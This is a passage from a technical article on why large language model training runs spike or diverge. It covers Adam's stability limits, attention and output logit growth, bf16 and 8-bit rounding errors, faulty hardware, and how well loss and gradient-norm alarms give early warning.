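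Exceeding the limit doesn't always produce a spike. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Maor Farid also trained a single-block transformer, using plain gradient descent on the full dataset at every step. In 144 runs that trained successfully, the largest curvature ended between 0% and 21% above 2/η, with a median of 7%. The loss went up and down slightly from step to step but kept falling overall. One explanation is that a growing oscillation pushes the weights towards lower curvature, which damps the oscillation. A spike would then occur only when the weights overshoot a long way before this correction takes effect.

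### The limit for Adam

Adam has a similar limit, but it applies to the preconditioned curvature because Adam divides each step by √v + ε. For a single weight, the preconditioned curvature is c / (√v + ε). Momentum with β1 = 0.9 raises the limit from 2/η to 38/η, as long as v changes slowly. This is because the gradient flips sign at every step at the edge of stability, so its running average m is only 1/19 of the current gradient.

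This means Adam can become unstable without any change in the shape of the loss. For example, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the limit on preconditioned curvature is 380,000. For a weight with a curvature of 1, the preconditioned curvature is about 100,000 when √v is 10⁻⁵, so training is stable. If the gradients shrink until √v is 10⁻⁶, the preconditioned curvature rises to about 990,000. The weight then starts to overshoot, its gradients grow, and v grows with them until the steps are small enough again. With a lower β2, v responds to the larger gradients sooner.

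This would explain why many spikes end by themselves within a few steps. It also connects the two accounts of Adam, since both the lag in v and the vanishing gradients involve weights whose √v is small when a larger gradient arrives. But the calculation leaves out the fact that real curvature involves many weights.

### What the remedies do

Lowering β2 is the simplest remedy, and it removed the loss spikes in the CLIP runs. But Wortsman and colleagues found that lowering it too far slowed learning, because v then averages so few gradients that it becomes noisy.

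Their preferred remedy is update clipping, which they took from Adafactor, an older optimizer. It divides a layer's learning rate by the RMS whenever the RMS is above 1. If every weight in the layer has the example gradient that jumps from 1 to 10, clipping changes the update from m/√v to m/g, which is 0.19 one step after the jump and never exceeds 1.

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 also removed the instability in ViT-Huge, but update clipping gave higher accuracy, possibly because gradient clipping depends on the whole model's gradient norm, which can change little when one layer's gradients grow. If a layer contributes 1% of the squared norm and its gradients grow tenfold, the total norm rises by only 41% and may not reach the limit. Gradient clipping also scales down the gradients of every layer, including those working normally.

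*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy, which deals with what happens after a gradient spike. In the language models it studied, which had 60 million to 1 billion parameters, individual gradients sometimes reached 1,000 times their usual size, and small bumps in the loss occurred at the same time.

Such an outlier makes v too large instead of too small. If a gradient is normally 1 and reaches 1,000 for one step, then with β2 = 0.999 and no clipping the weight is still moving at less than half its normal speed 5,800 steps later. With β2 = 0.95, the setting most language-model runs use, it is back to half speed after about 190 steps.

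SPAM resets m and v to zero at regular intervals, then warms the learning rate up again over 150 steps because the new averages are unreliable at first. Between resets, it shrinks any gradient far above its own √v, for example more than 50 times as large. The tenfold jump in the earlier example is too small to trigger this, so SPAM protects against extreme outliers rather than moderate, lasting changes.

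Huang and colleagues report that SPAM gave lower perplexity than Adam, with or without gradient clipping, at several model sizes. In a separate test on the 60-million-parameter model, setting the abnormal gradients to zero also lowered perplexity, though all the perplexities were close to 34. But none of the runs in which they examined the gradients had a severe loss spike, so their results don't show that SPAM would prevent one in a large run.

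### No rounding error and no new mechanism

The two-weight model spikes even in exact arithmetic, and it has nothing like an attention pattern that could form or break. So an oversized update is enough to cause a spike, followed by a recovery if the weights reach a flatter region.

Rounding and overflow can still make an instability worse. In one fp16 run, Wortsman and colleagues saw an RMS spike in the patch embedding, followed by a loss spike with very large activations and gradients. Some gradients overflowed, and the loss scalar dropped many times. With PyTorch's default settings, the scalar would have needed thousands of steps to recover. A falling loss scalar, like the one Meta saw in OPT-175B, can therefore be the result of an optimization instability and not its cause.

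You also can't tell from the spike why the gradient changed. The gradient might have grown because the batch contained a page of repeated text, or because another part of the network had just learned something new. If the gradients are the same in both cases, Adam makes the same update.

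## How do growing logits and rounding errors end in divergence?

An oversized update can raise the loss within a few steps. Other failures develop over thousands of steps, as some quantity inside the model grows while the loss still looks normal. In the best-studied cases, the logits grow. Attention logits determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, and output logits score the candidates for the next one. Both can become very large, and 16-bit formats have the widest gaps between the numbers they can represent when those numbers are large.

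### When attention settles on one token

In each attention head, the logit for an earlier token is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1.

If two earlier tokens have logits of 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the logits grow tenfold, to 10 and 0, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005. Attention is now nearly one-hot, with almost all of the weight on one token. This is hard to undo because a small change in a logit changes the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is either token's weight, and that factor has fallen from 0.2 to 0.00005. The head therefore gets almost no training signal to move weight to the other token.

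Very large logits also make attention sensitive to small relative changes in the logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10,000 and 9,995, so the first gets 99.3% of the weight. If an update lowers the first logit by just 0.1%, to 9,990, the second token gets 99.3% instead, and its value vector now dominates the head's output.

Dehghani and colleagues saw attention logits grow while training a vision model with 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the problem in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. They trained models of many sizes for 100,000 steps each, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates.

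The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became more closely aligned. Each attention logit depends on two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys, so doubling the weights in both quadruples the logit. Doubling the weights in an ordinary layer only doubles its output. Attention logits are therefore the first values to become extreme as the weights grow. The logits also grew in a version of attention without a softmax, so the softmax did not cause the growth.

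QK-norm, which Marin added mid-run, prevents this by controlling the length of the queries and keys. After layer normalization, a vector with d entries has a length of about √d, regardless of how large the weights that produced it are. The dot product of two such vectors is at most d, and attention divides it by √d, so the logit is at most √d, or 11.3 when d is 128. A learned scale in the normalization can raise this limit, but growth in the query and key weights no longer makes the logits larger. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

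### Predicting a divergence from smaller runs

Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether small runs could predict this failure in a larger model. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000, and every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this logit against model size. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 suggested that the logit would exceed 10,000 in a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a logit close to the predicted value.

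Wortsman and colleagues then looked for other trends that might cause problems in larger models. They found that gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased, and were approaching Adam's ε of 10⁻⁸. Once gradients fall below ε, the weights practically stop changing, as in Molybog and colleagues' theory. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss in a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3.

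These predictions worked better than the trial runs for OPT and Marin 32B, which had not shown that the full runs would become unstable. The largest attention logit in a small model shows how close the model is to failing, at least for this type of failure, even when the loss curve is smooth. But only one predicted divergence was tested, at a learning rate about 70 times that of the K2-Horizon flagship. The work also concerns slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, and all the models used bf16, so it can't show whether rounding contributed.

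### Output logits and z-loss

The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between the output logits. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The ordinary training loss therefore doesn't stop all the logits from drifting up or down together.

Google saw output logits drift while training PaLM and added a penalty called z-loss:

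total loss = training loss + λ (ln Z)²

Z is the sum of exp(a(i)) over the vocabulary, where a(i) is the logit of token i, and λ is 10⁻⁴. When ln Z is 1, the penalty is only 0.0001 nats. If the logits drift down until ln Z is −100, the penalty is 1 nat, which is more than the K2-Horizon flagship's training loss. The gradient of the penalty pushes the logits back up.

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift too. In a 2.4-million-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and training diverged towards the end, later than in the failure caused by attention logits. The same divergence occurred in models of every size they tested without weight decay (the slight shrinking of the weights at each step), and z-loss prevented it. Weight decay also helped the larger models.

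### Why Adam makes the logits drift

Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to an imbalance in Adam's updates that earlier researchers had identified. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p − y, where p is the token's predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the y values each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero. If the vector entering the output layer stays the same, a plain gradient step raises some logits and lowers others without changing their average.

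Adam breaks this balance because it scales each weight's update separately. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have gradients of −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to zero. If the third token is rare and its gradients have usually been small, the values of √v might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Ignoring momentum, Adam divides each gradient by its √v, which gives −1, 1 and 3. These average 1, so the update lowers the average logit. Such small shifts can add up over many thousands of steps.

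In exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. The model would learn the same things at an average logit of −1,000 as at 0.

The drift matters in bf16 because the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is 2^(e−7) for values from 2^e up to 2^(e+1), so it is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, 0.5 between 64 and 128, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

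If a softmax has only two logits, 0.1 and 0.2, their probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525. Adding 100 to both gives 100.1 and 100.2, which bf16 rounds to 100, so the probabilities become 0.5 each. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax to avoid overflow, but doing so after the rounding can't restore the difference. In fp32, the gap between representable numbers near 100 is less than 0.00001, so the difference would survive.

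### The order of failure

Chen and colleagues compared bf16 with fp32 in 28-million-parameter models, changing only the precision of the output layer. One bf16 version was the usual mixed setup, which calculates in bf16 but stores the weights in fp32. The other also stored the output layer's weights and optimizer averages in bf16. Each model trained on 16 billion tokens, about 570 per parameter. They counted a run as failed if, after the midpoint, its evaluation loss stayed at least 0.01 above its previous best for three evaluations in a row.

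| Peak learning rate | Failures, all bf16 | Failures, mixed | Failures, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the all-bf16 runs failed earliest, the mixed runs failed later, and the fp32 runs lasted to the end. Before each failure, the gap between the bf16 logits and the same logits recomputed in fp32 grew by orders of magnitude.

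A remedy called μ-centering provides further evidence. After each step, it subtracts the average of the output layer's rows (one per token) from every row. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, this would not change the model's predictions. Yet it prevented the failure in all five mixed-precision runs at a learning rate of 0.1, as did z-loss. Switching the output layer from AdamW to gradient descent with momentum also prevented it, because that optimizer keeps the updates balanced.

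Drift in the average logit does not explain every failure. Models with 162 million parameters and no learned scale in their normalization layers still diverged with μ-centering at learning rates of 0.21 and above. Rounding errors can also enter through the gradient of the loss, which other researchers have linked to spikes in grokking experiments. When Chen and colleagues corrected that error, all five of their all-bf16 runs still failed, though later than before.

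The main limitation is size, because Chen and colleagues varied precision only in the 28-million-parameter models. Their 404-million-parameter models also diverged late, but all of them used mixed precision. At 1.4 billion parameters, they compared remedies with one run per remedy. Their late-divergence experiments also used small batches and no weight decay, both of which make models fail sooner. The lowest learning rate at which any 28-million-parameter model failed was about 20 times that of the K2-Horizon flagship. Using fp32 might only delay failure past the end of these runs, since the logits kept growing in fp32 too.

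### Rounding errors that all point the same way

Rounding inside attention can also destabilize training. FlashAttention is widely used software that computes attention in blocks, without storing the full table of attention weights. It is mathematically equivalent to ordinary attention but rounds at different points. Users had reported for more than two years that training GPT-2, a small older language model, with FlashAttention in bf16 could make the loss explode after several thousand steps.

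Qiu and Yao (2026), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such failure to a single multiplication. They recorded the batches from a failed run and reused them in the same order, so the data could not explain differences between runs. Using FlashAttention only in the second layer was enough to reproduce the failure, and replacing FlashAttention in that layer alone prevented it. Training was also stable when they used fp32 just for multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors (the information each token passes on).

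The error arises when two earlier tokens tie for the highest attention logit. The software subtracts the highest logit before taking exponentials, so both tokens get a weight of exactly 1 before normalization, and their value vectors are added to the sum unchanged. In one case, the two vectors had entries of −2.40625 and −2.296875 in the same position. Their sum, −4.703125, is exactly halfway between two neighbouring bf16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. Small contributions from other tokens had already moved the running total slightly further from zero, so the result rounded to −4.71875.

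Each of these errors is tiny, and random rounding errors mostly cancel, but these repeatedly had the same sign because most of the value entries in this position were negative. FlashAttention reuses the rounded output to compute gradients. The resulting gradient errors were similar across tokens and training steps, so they built up in the query weights until the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao fixed this by subtracting a different number whenever there is a tie, so that no provisional weight is exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, this does not change the result. With the fix, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion. But they tested only GPT-2 models, and the fix may not work on other models. When another team tried their published code on a 450-million-parameter model, training stalled within the first few billion tokens.

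*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower failure in a newer version, FlashAttention-3. The model trained normally for 25 billion tokens, and then its gradient norm grew a thousandfold. Its loss ended 0.2 nats above that of a matching run with fp32 attention, even though no overflow occurred at any point.

The cause resembles the imbalance in the output layer. For each query, the gradients with respect to the attention logits should add up to zero, so that any component the keys share cancels. FlashAttention-3 rounds these gradients to bf16 before multiplying them by the keys, and the rounded gradients may no longer add up to zero. In one example, four keys share a first entry of 65,536, and the gradients are 1 + 3/1,024, −1, −3/1,024 and 0. Rounding changes the first gradient to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1,024. After scaling by 1/8, the first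 entry of the query's gradient is −24 instead of 0.

This error also makes the attention logits grow. After 33.6 billion tokens, the typical attention logit in layer 11 was about 51,000 with FlashAttention-3 and 7 with fp32 attention. Larger logits came with larger keys, which made the gradient error worse. Rounding can therefore cause logit growth that looks like an effect of the learning rate. It may have contributed to the growth that Wortsman and colleagues saw, although the growth they found without a softmax must have had another cause.

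Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried a known fix for the first half of the calculation, which computes the attention output. The gradient norm stayed low, and the loss ended only 0.01 to 0.02 nats above the fp32 run. But the typical logit in layer 11 still reached about 49,000, and in captured samples, the median error in the query gradients was more than twice the size of the correct gradient. The loss curve can therefore look nearly normal while the gradients are wrong. Restoring the zero sum after rounding reduced the error to 0.34% and made each training step 4.7% slower.

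### Eight-bit block formats

Newer chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but much coarser than bf16. The Microscaling formats divide numbers into blocks, usually of 32, and store one shared scale for each block to cover a wide range of sizes. Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters in bf16 and several 8-bit and 6-bit formats. All the bf16 runs converged, but some models in the low-precision formats diverged and never recovered, especially large ones that trained for a long time. The gradient norm usually rose gradually before the loss jumped.

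They traced part of the problem to the learned scales in layer normalization, which tend to be close together. One block includes the values 0.897, 0.884 and 0.904. The format divides the values in a block by a shared power of two, here 1/512 (the paper gives 1/256, but its own formula gives 1/512), which turns these three into about 459, 452 and 463. The largest number this 8-bit format can hold is 448, so all three become 448, or 0.875 after scaling back, and the learned differences between them are lost.

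Su and colleagues trained small artificial networks twice, once in fp32 and once in low precision, with the same starting weights and batches, to separate the effects of rounding from those of oversized updates. At a learning rate of 0.0005, two of the fp32 networks became unstable, compared with six of the 8-bit ones. At 0.001, instabilities appeared in every format. So low precision caused some of the instabilities, but not all of them.

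One artificial network was stable in fp32 but diverged at about step 5,090 when trained in 8-bit. Switching the 8-bit run to fp32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Anand and Su (2025), in an article about the study, suggest that by then the accumulated rounding error had damaged the weights beyond what fp32 could repair.

Training in 8 bits is still possible if some of the calculation uses higher precision. When Su and colleagues kept the activations in bf16 and stored only the weights in the 8-bit format described above, their language models trained stably and matched the loss of the bf16 models.

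### Faulty hardware

A chip can also calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such faults can produce invalid numbers, short spikes in the loss, gradient norm and attention logits, or lasting changes to the weights. A short spike from a faulty chip could therefore look like one from an oversized update. Their remedy is to recompute the latest training step when a detector flags a suspicious update.

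*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on machines known to be faulty. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong on CosmosQA, a reading test. On another task, the loss curves from the faulty machines were identical to the curve from a healthy one. Corruption can also affect training for an unknown period before it shows in the loss.

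*TrainSDC* (2026) measures how many injected faults a set of checks can catch. The checks caught 71% of 1,209 faults in a model with 1 billion parameters and 63% of 1,209 faults in one with 0.6 billion. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Faults that altered only 10 numbers were the hardest to detect, and the checks caught just over 40% of them in both models. These detection rates for artificial faults don't measure how often real chips corrupt a training run.

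### Changing only the precision

A team can test whether a spike depends on rounding or overflow by repeating the same stretch of training in fp32, with the same starting weights, optimizer state and batches. If the spike disappears, rounding or overflow was necessary for it. If it remains, the updates were probably too large.

An fp32 rerun can show that rounding contributed to a divergence only if it starts early enough. In Su and colleagues' network, a rerun from step 5,080 would still have failed, and engineers might have wrongly ruled out rounding. They would have correctly identified it as a cause by starting from step 4,500.

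A single successful rerun is also weak evidence, because any tiny change can put training on a slightly different path. The K2-Horizon flagship got past a spike after a rollback without a change in precision. Repeated runs give stronger evidence. At a learning rate of 0.1, Chen and colleagues found that all five mixed-precision runs failed and none of the five fp32 runs did. If precision made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall in the mixed-precision group would be 1 in 252.

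A more direct method is to freeze the weights and compute the same gradient at both precisions, so that the paths cannot separate. Chen, Dong and colleagues did this after 33.6 billion tokens. When they recomputed the gradients of just two attention layers in fp32, the gradient norm of the whole model fell by a factor of more than 100, which means that almost all of the gradient they had observed was rounding error.

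By this standard, the late divergences in the 28-million-parameter models, both FlashAttention failures, and the 8-bit failures where the matching fp32 runs stayed stable were numerical. The optimizer contributed to some of them. Adam, for example, made the output logits drift. Changing the optimizer can therefore cure a numerical failure, so a successful change doesn't show whether the failure was numerical. Silent corruption is a separate case, because a chip that works correctly would avoid it at the same precision.

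Optimization most likely caused the instabilities that Su and colleagues saw in fp32. We don't know whether optimization or rounding error caused the instabilities in the largest runs. OPT's falling loss scalar is consistent with either. In their documented responses to spikes, the teams behind PaLM, Marin 32B and the K2-Horizon flagship changed the batches, the checkpoint, the optimizer or the model, but never the precision alone.

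## What can the alarms on a training run detect, and how early?

An alarm is most useful if it leaves time to act. An early switch to fp32 saved Su and colleagues' 8-bit network from diverging, but a late one did not. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) distinguishes detecting a failure already under way from warning of it before it begins. The paper is about monitors that watch a model as it writes text, but the distinction also applies to training. Counting every moment after the onset as a success can give a high score to a detector that is never early. To test for early warning, researchers have to mark the onset, fix the alarm threshold in advance, and count the alarms before the onset separately.

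Most automatic alarms on large training runs detect a loss spike only after it has started. The system in *DeepSeek-V4* then does a short rollback, while the one in *Every FLOP Counts* skips the update. The monitor for the K2-Horizon flagship also detects spikes after they start, and the K2 Team has published its exact rules.

### K2-Horizon's loss monitor

The monitor that *K2-Horizon* describes is a program that runs alongside training and uses only the training loss:

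1. Every 30 minutes, it reads the loss at each step of the past 35 minutes. The five-minute overlap helps it recognize a rise that began just before the previous check.
2. It searches for 10 consecutive steps in which every loss is above 0.97 and the highest is above 1.2.
3. If it finds them, it relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of these steps. Checkpoints are 250 steps apart.
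4. It also applies a looser test, which looks for 5 consecutive steps with every loss above 0.95 and the highest above 0.99. This test only sends a notification.

The design comes from *K2-V2*, which explains its two conditions. Every loss in the window must be high, which filters out brief jumps, and one must be very high, which avoids a rollback when the loss is raised but stable.

When the loss is normally about 0.9, the monitor does not flag many of the flagship's spikes. The single-step jump from 0.89 to 1.07 triggers neither test because the losses around it are below 0.95, and even a single step with a loss of 18 would trigger neither. Half of the phase 1 spikes on the accepted trajectory lasted four steps or fewer, which is too short for both tests. The K2 Team intended this, since short spikes usually do little harm and every rollback uses computing time.

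The spike that began at step 84,114 easily meets the restart test, because the loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps. But the monitor can respond only at its next check. If a step took ten seconds, up to 180 steps could pass before then. The rule would then restart the run from step 84,000.

This delay wastes computing time but does not affect the final model, because the rollback discards everything after the checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint by when the loss rose is a more serious weakness, because the spike may return if the weights were already close to instability by then. In this case the run resumed from step 82,001, about 2,000 steps further back than the rule requires, and the spike did not recur.

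The monitor can also resume the run from the same checkpoint any number of times until an engineer steps in, as the replays near step 199,500 showed.

MindSpore's *Training High Availability*, a guide to Huawei's training software, describes the opposite policy. The software stops training when the gradient norm reaches a fixed threshold, then repeats the step from a checkpoint. If the norm is too high again, the software records the value and continues. In the guide's example, the threshold is 44, and the norm is 45.702 on the first attempt and 45.706 on the second. A one-off hardware fault would probably have disappeared on the second attempt, so the nearly identical values suggest that the weights and the batch caused the high norm. This policy avoids repeating the same step endlessly, but it also lets the run continue through a spike that the weights and the batch reliably produce.

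### Does the gradient norm rise first?

A gradient-norm alarm would give early warning if the norm rose well before the loss. The K2 Team tested this on the flagship by using the gradient norm in the preceding steps to model the chance that a spike begins at a given step. The model also accounted for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike and the last restart.

The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The gradient norm 11 to 100 steps before the spike added no measurable predictive information. The K2 Team adds that a rise so close to the start of a spike may be part of the spike itself.

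Most alarms based on this signal would be false. Phase 1 had about one spike per 2,500 steps on the accepted trajectory, so even when the signal is two standard deviations above normal, the chance that a spike starts at the next step is only about 1 in 700. If these elevations follow a bell curve, an alarm set at that level would flag about 4,800 of the 210,000 steps and catch about 7 of the 83 spikes.

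*2 OLMo 2 Furious* seems to contradict this finding, because in Ai2's experiments the more dramatic spikes in the gradient norm often came before loss spikes. But Ai2 doesn't say how many steps before, and the two findings are compatible if it was only a few.

A table by Huang and colleagues suggests that gradient spikes can come shortly before bumps in the loss. It lists four bumps in the loss of a 60-million-parameter model trained on two datasets. For three of them, gradients in at least one of the sampled layers spiked one or two steps earlier. The table shows no gradient spike near the fourth, at step 328.

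The two teams also asked different questions. Ai2 observed that gradient spikes often precede loss spikes, but the reliability of an alarm depends on how often a gradient spike is followed by a loss spike. Suppose a run has 200 gradient spikes and 20 loss spikes, and a different gradient spike precedes each loss spike. An alarm on gradient spikes would warn of every loss spike, but 90% of its warnings would be false. Ai2 found that spikes were more frequent in the gradient norm than in the loss.

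The method of measurement may matter too. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) borrows Ai2's spike score and describes it as counting gradient norms more than seven standard deviations from the mean of the last 1,000 steps. The score therefore picks out single extreme values, while the K2 Team measured whether the norm was elevated over a window. If that means an average, a tenfold jump at one step would raise the geometric mean of the norm by 26% over a ten-step window but by only 2.6% over a 90-step window. The K2 Team's result would then be good evidence against a sustained early rise but weaker evidence against an isolated early spike.

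Over thousands of steps, the gradient norm might show that a run is becoming more prone to loss spikes, but its level is not a reliable measure of risk across runs. In Ai2's earlier model, the norm grew slowly as spikes became more frequent. In *K2-V2*, it peaked halfway through training, although loss spikes were most frequent in the first 20%.

### Signals closer to the cause

Each training step computes the loss, then the gradients, then the update. An oversized update therefore can't affect the loss until the next step, so an alarm on update size always gives at least one step of warning. In the CLIP models, most loss spikes came one to eight steps after the second-moment estimate had become out of date. In Marin's training, an unusually large update came before every loss spike.

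A warning one step before a spike is early enough for software that checks each update before applying it, but too late for an engineer or a program that runs every 30 minutes. Even automatic action may not prevent the spike, since limiting the size of the updates made little difference in Marin's run. The large updates may have been a symptom of the problem that caused the spikes.

The second-moment estimate can give a longer warning. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a transformer trained on language with β2 = 0.999 that had seven loss spikes. Before each one, the estimate for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank by about 0.1% per step. This is the fastest it can shrink at that setting, so the new gradients must have been close to zero. At this rate, the square root of the estimate takes about 1,400 steps to halve. With β2 = 0.95, which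 most large runs use, it can halve in 27 steps, so the warning could be much shorter.

Before one spike in the same work, the gradient norm fell in some layers, so an alarm triggered only by a rise in the norm would have missed this sign. All seven spikes matched sustained periods when the curvature along the gradient exceeded the stability limit, but random variation between batches made it hard to predict exactly when a spike would occur.

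Another possible signal is attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that links instability to a collapse in this entropy. Weights of 0.73 and 0.27 on two tokens have an entropy of 0.58 nats, while weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005 have an entropy of about 0.0005 nats. However, an entropy alarm could also go off when a useful mechanism forms, because a head that has learned to copy names puts nearly all its attention on one earlier token.

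Logit size and rounding error can both rise long before a slow divergence, but rounding error is the more specific warning sign. In the small models of Chen and colleagues, the output logits also grew in the healthy fp32 runs, so an alarm on logit size would have given false alarms.

| Signal | What it responds to | Lead time | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Worse predictions on the current batch, or harder text | None | Problems that are still building up |
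| Gradient norm | Abnormal batches, unstable weights, rounding errors in gradients | Usually ten steps or fewer | Changes in a single layer; most rises lead to no loss spike |
| Update size | Steps that are too large, for example because Adam's averages are out of date | One to eight steps in CLIP models | Layers without a monitor; many false alarms |
| Activation norm | Growing values inside the model, risk of overflow in fp16 | Not measured; helped Meta choose restart points | Changes in what a layer computes that leave the norm the same |
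| Logit size | Growing attention or output logits | Possibly thousands of steps before a slow divergence | Fast spikes with other causes; can't separate harmful growth from harmless |
| Rounding error | Differences between low- and high-precision results | Rises before late divergences in small models; lead not measured at large scale | Oversized updates; calculations that nobody repeats at higher precision |
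| Validation loss by domain | Worse predictions on fixed text of one kind | None, plus a delay until the next evaluation | Kinds of text missing from the test; brief changes between evaluations |

### A harmless change in the data

The start of phase 2 in the K2-Horizon flagship is a good test for false alarms. The new data mixture raised the average loss from 0.88 to 1.10 for the first 100 steps, and the loss was still 1.01 at step 50,000.

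Under the old limits, the first condition of the restart test, ten steps in a row with loss above 0.97, would normally have been met throughout this early period. A single step above 1.2 would then have been enough to trigger a rollback, which a single high step could never do in phase 1. The average of 1.10 doesn't show whether any of the first 100 steps exceeded 1.2, so we can't tell whether the old rule would have restarted the run immediately.

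The looser test would have failed more clearly, sending notifications for tens of thousands of steps about a run that was working as planned, because ordinary losses around 1.10 or 1.01 are above both of its limits. The K2 Team warns that the limits must be adjusted when the range of the loss changes.

Limits that are too high can miss large increases in loss. In the last stage of mid-training, the flagship's loss fell from 0.45 to 0.41. With the phase 1 limits, it could have doubled from 0.45 to 0.90 without triggering either test, even though the model's typical probability for the correct token would have dropped from 64% to 41%.

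A relative measure such as the spike z-score adjusts to a new level. If its window had continued across the change of data, it would have flagged the first steps of phase 2 and stopped flagging after about 1,000 steps. It would do the same after lasting damage to the model.

If training loss rises while validation loss on unchanged text stays level, the training text has probably become harder. If both rise, the model has become worse at predicting the validation text. Calculating loss by domain can also reveal a problem that the overall loss hides. For example, if code makes up 10% of a batch and the loss on code rises by 0.3, the overall loss rises by only 0.03, from 0.89 to 0.92, and neither K2-Horizon test goes off.

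### A sudden improvement

K2-Horizon's monitor responds only when the loss rises. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in a single step because the model has learned to copy names from earlier in the text. Neither of the monitor's tests would go off. If the model lost this ability 5,000 steps later and the loss returned to 0.90, they still wouldn't go off, because 0.90 is below all the limits. The improvement would make the monitor less sensitive, because the loss would have to rise further to reach the limits.

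The spike z-score would also ignore the drop, but it would probably flag the return to 0.90, because by then the rolling median would have fallen to 0.80. A two-sided version could flag both changes, but it would also flag many harmless drops. For example, the flagship's average loss fell from 0.65 at the end of the first mid-training stage to 0.51 at the start of the second, which used different data and longer sequences. A two-sided alarm might also have flagged the regular dips that duplicate documents caused in the Mellum2 run.

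A one-sided alarm also misses a run that stops learning. Near the end of K2-V2's pretraining, the norm of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team took this as a sign that learning had stalled, possibly because of limited numerical precision. The loss changes very slowly at this stage anyway, so a loss alarm would not go off if learning stopped.

### What an engineer can see in the same curve

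An engineer could tell that the rise in loss at the start of phase 2 was probably harmless, because it began exactly when the team switched the data and the learning rate was almost zero. The first 100 steps of warmup add up to only about five steps at the full learning rate, so the weights had probably changed very little. The monitor's rules only compare the loss with fixed numbers, so they can't take the data switch or the learning rate into account.

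The engineer would also notice the sudden improvement, a slow upward drift, or a dip that returns at regular intervals, but the loss curve would not show whether the improvement came from a new mechanism or from easier text. Some differences become visible only afterwards. For example, Marin's team could tell its one lasting spike from the harmless ones only when the loss did not return to its old level.

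*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could predict the rest of a run's curve from its first 20%, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of its code. The test covered 682 real runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On smooth loss curves, the best language model's typical error was 66% lower than the error from repeating the last known value. But neither the language models nor the other forecasting methods reliably identified runs that would later fail.

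This result is stronger evidence about the early loss curve than about monitoring in general. For pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the forecasters saw ten averages of the loss, each covering 2% of the run. In a run of 450,000 steps, each average would cover 9,000 steps, and a single-step jump of 0.18 in the loss would raise it by only 0.00002. They also did not see gradient norms or attention logits over time. These might have helped in some cases, since Wortsman and colleagues correctly predicted a divergence from the attention logits of smaller models.

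## Which changes inside a model have shown in its loss curve?

In two well-studied cases, researchers have matched a period early in training when the loss fell faster to a new mechanism inside a language model. One mechanism is the induction head, which copies repeated text. The other is a set of attention heads that follow the grammar of a sentence.

### How an induction head works

The article in the earlier example mentions "Ilse Brandvold" and later just "Ilse". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in different layers that would together predict "Brandvold" after the second "Ilse", if each name is a single token. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "Brandvold" also records that "Ilse" came before it. When "Ilse" appears again, the head in the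 later layer, called the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Brandvold" and raises its logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurs in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads with random text. They give the model the same random sequence twice and check whether a head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit.

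### A bend in the loss curve

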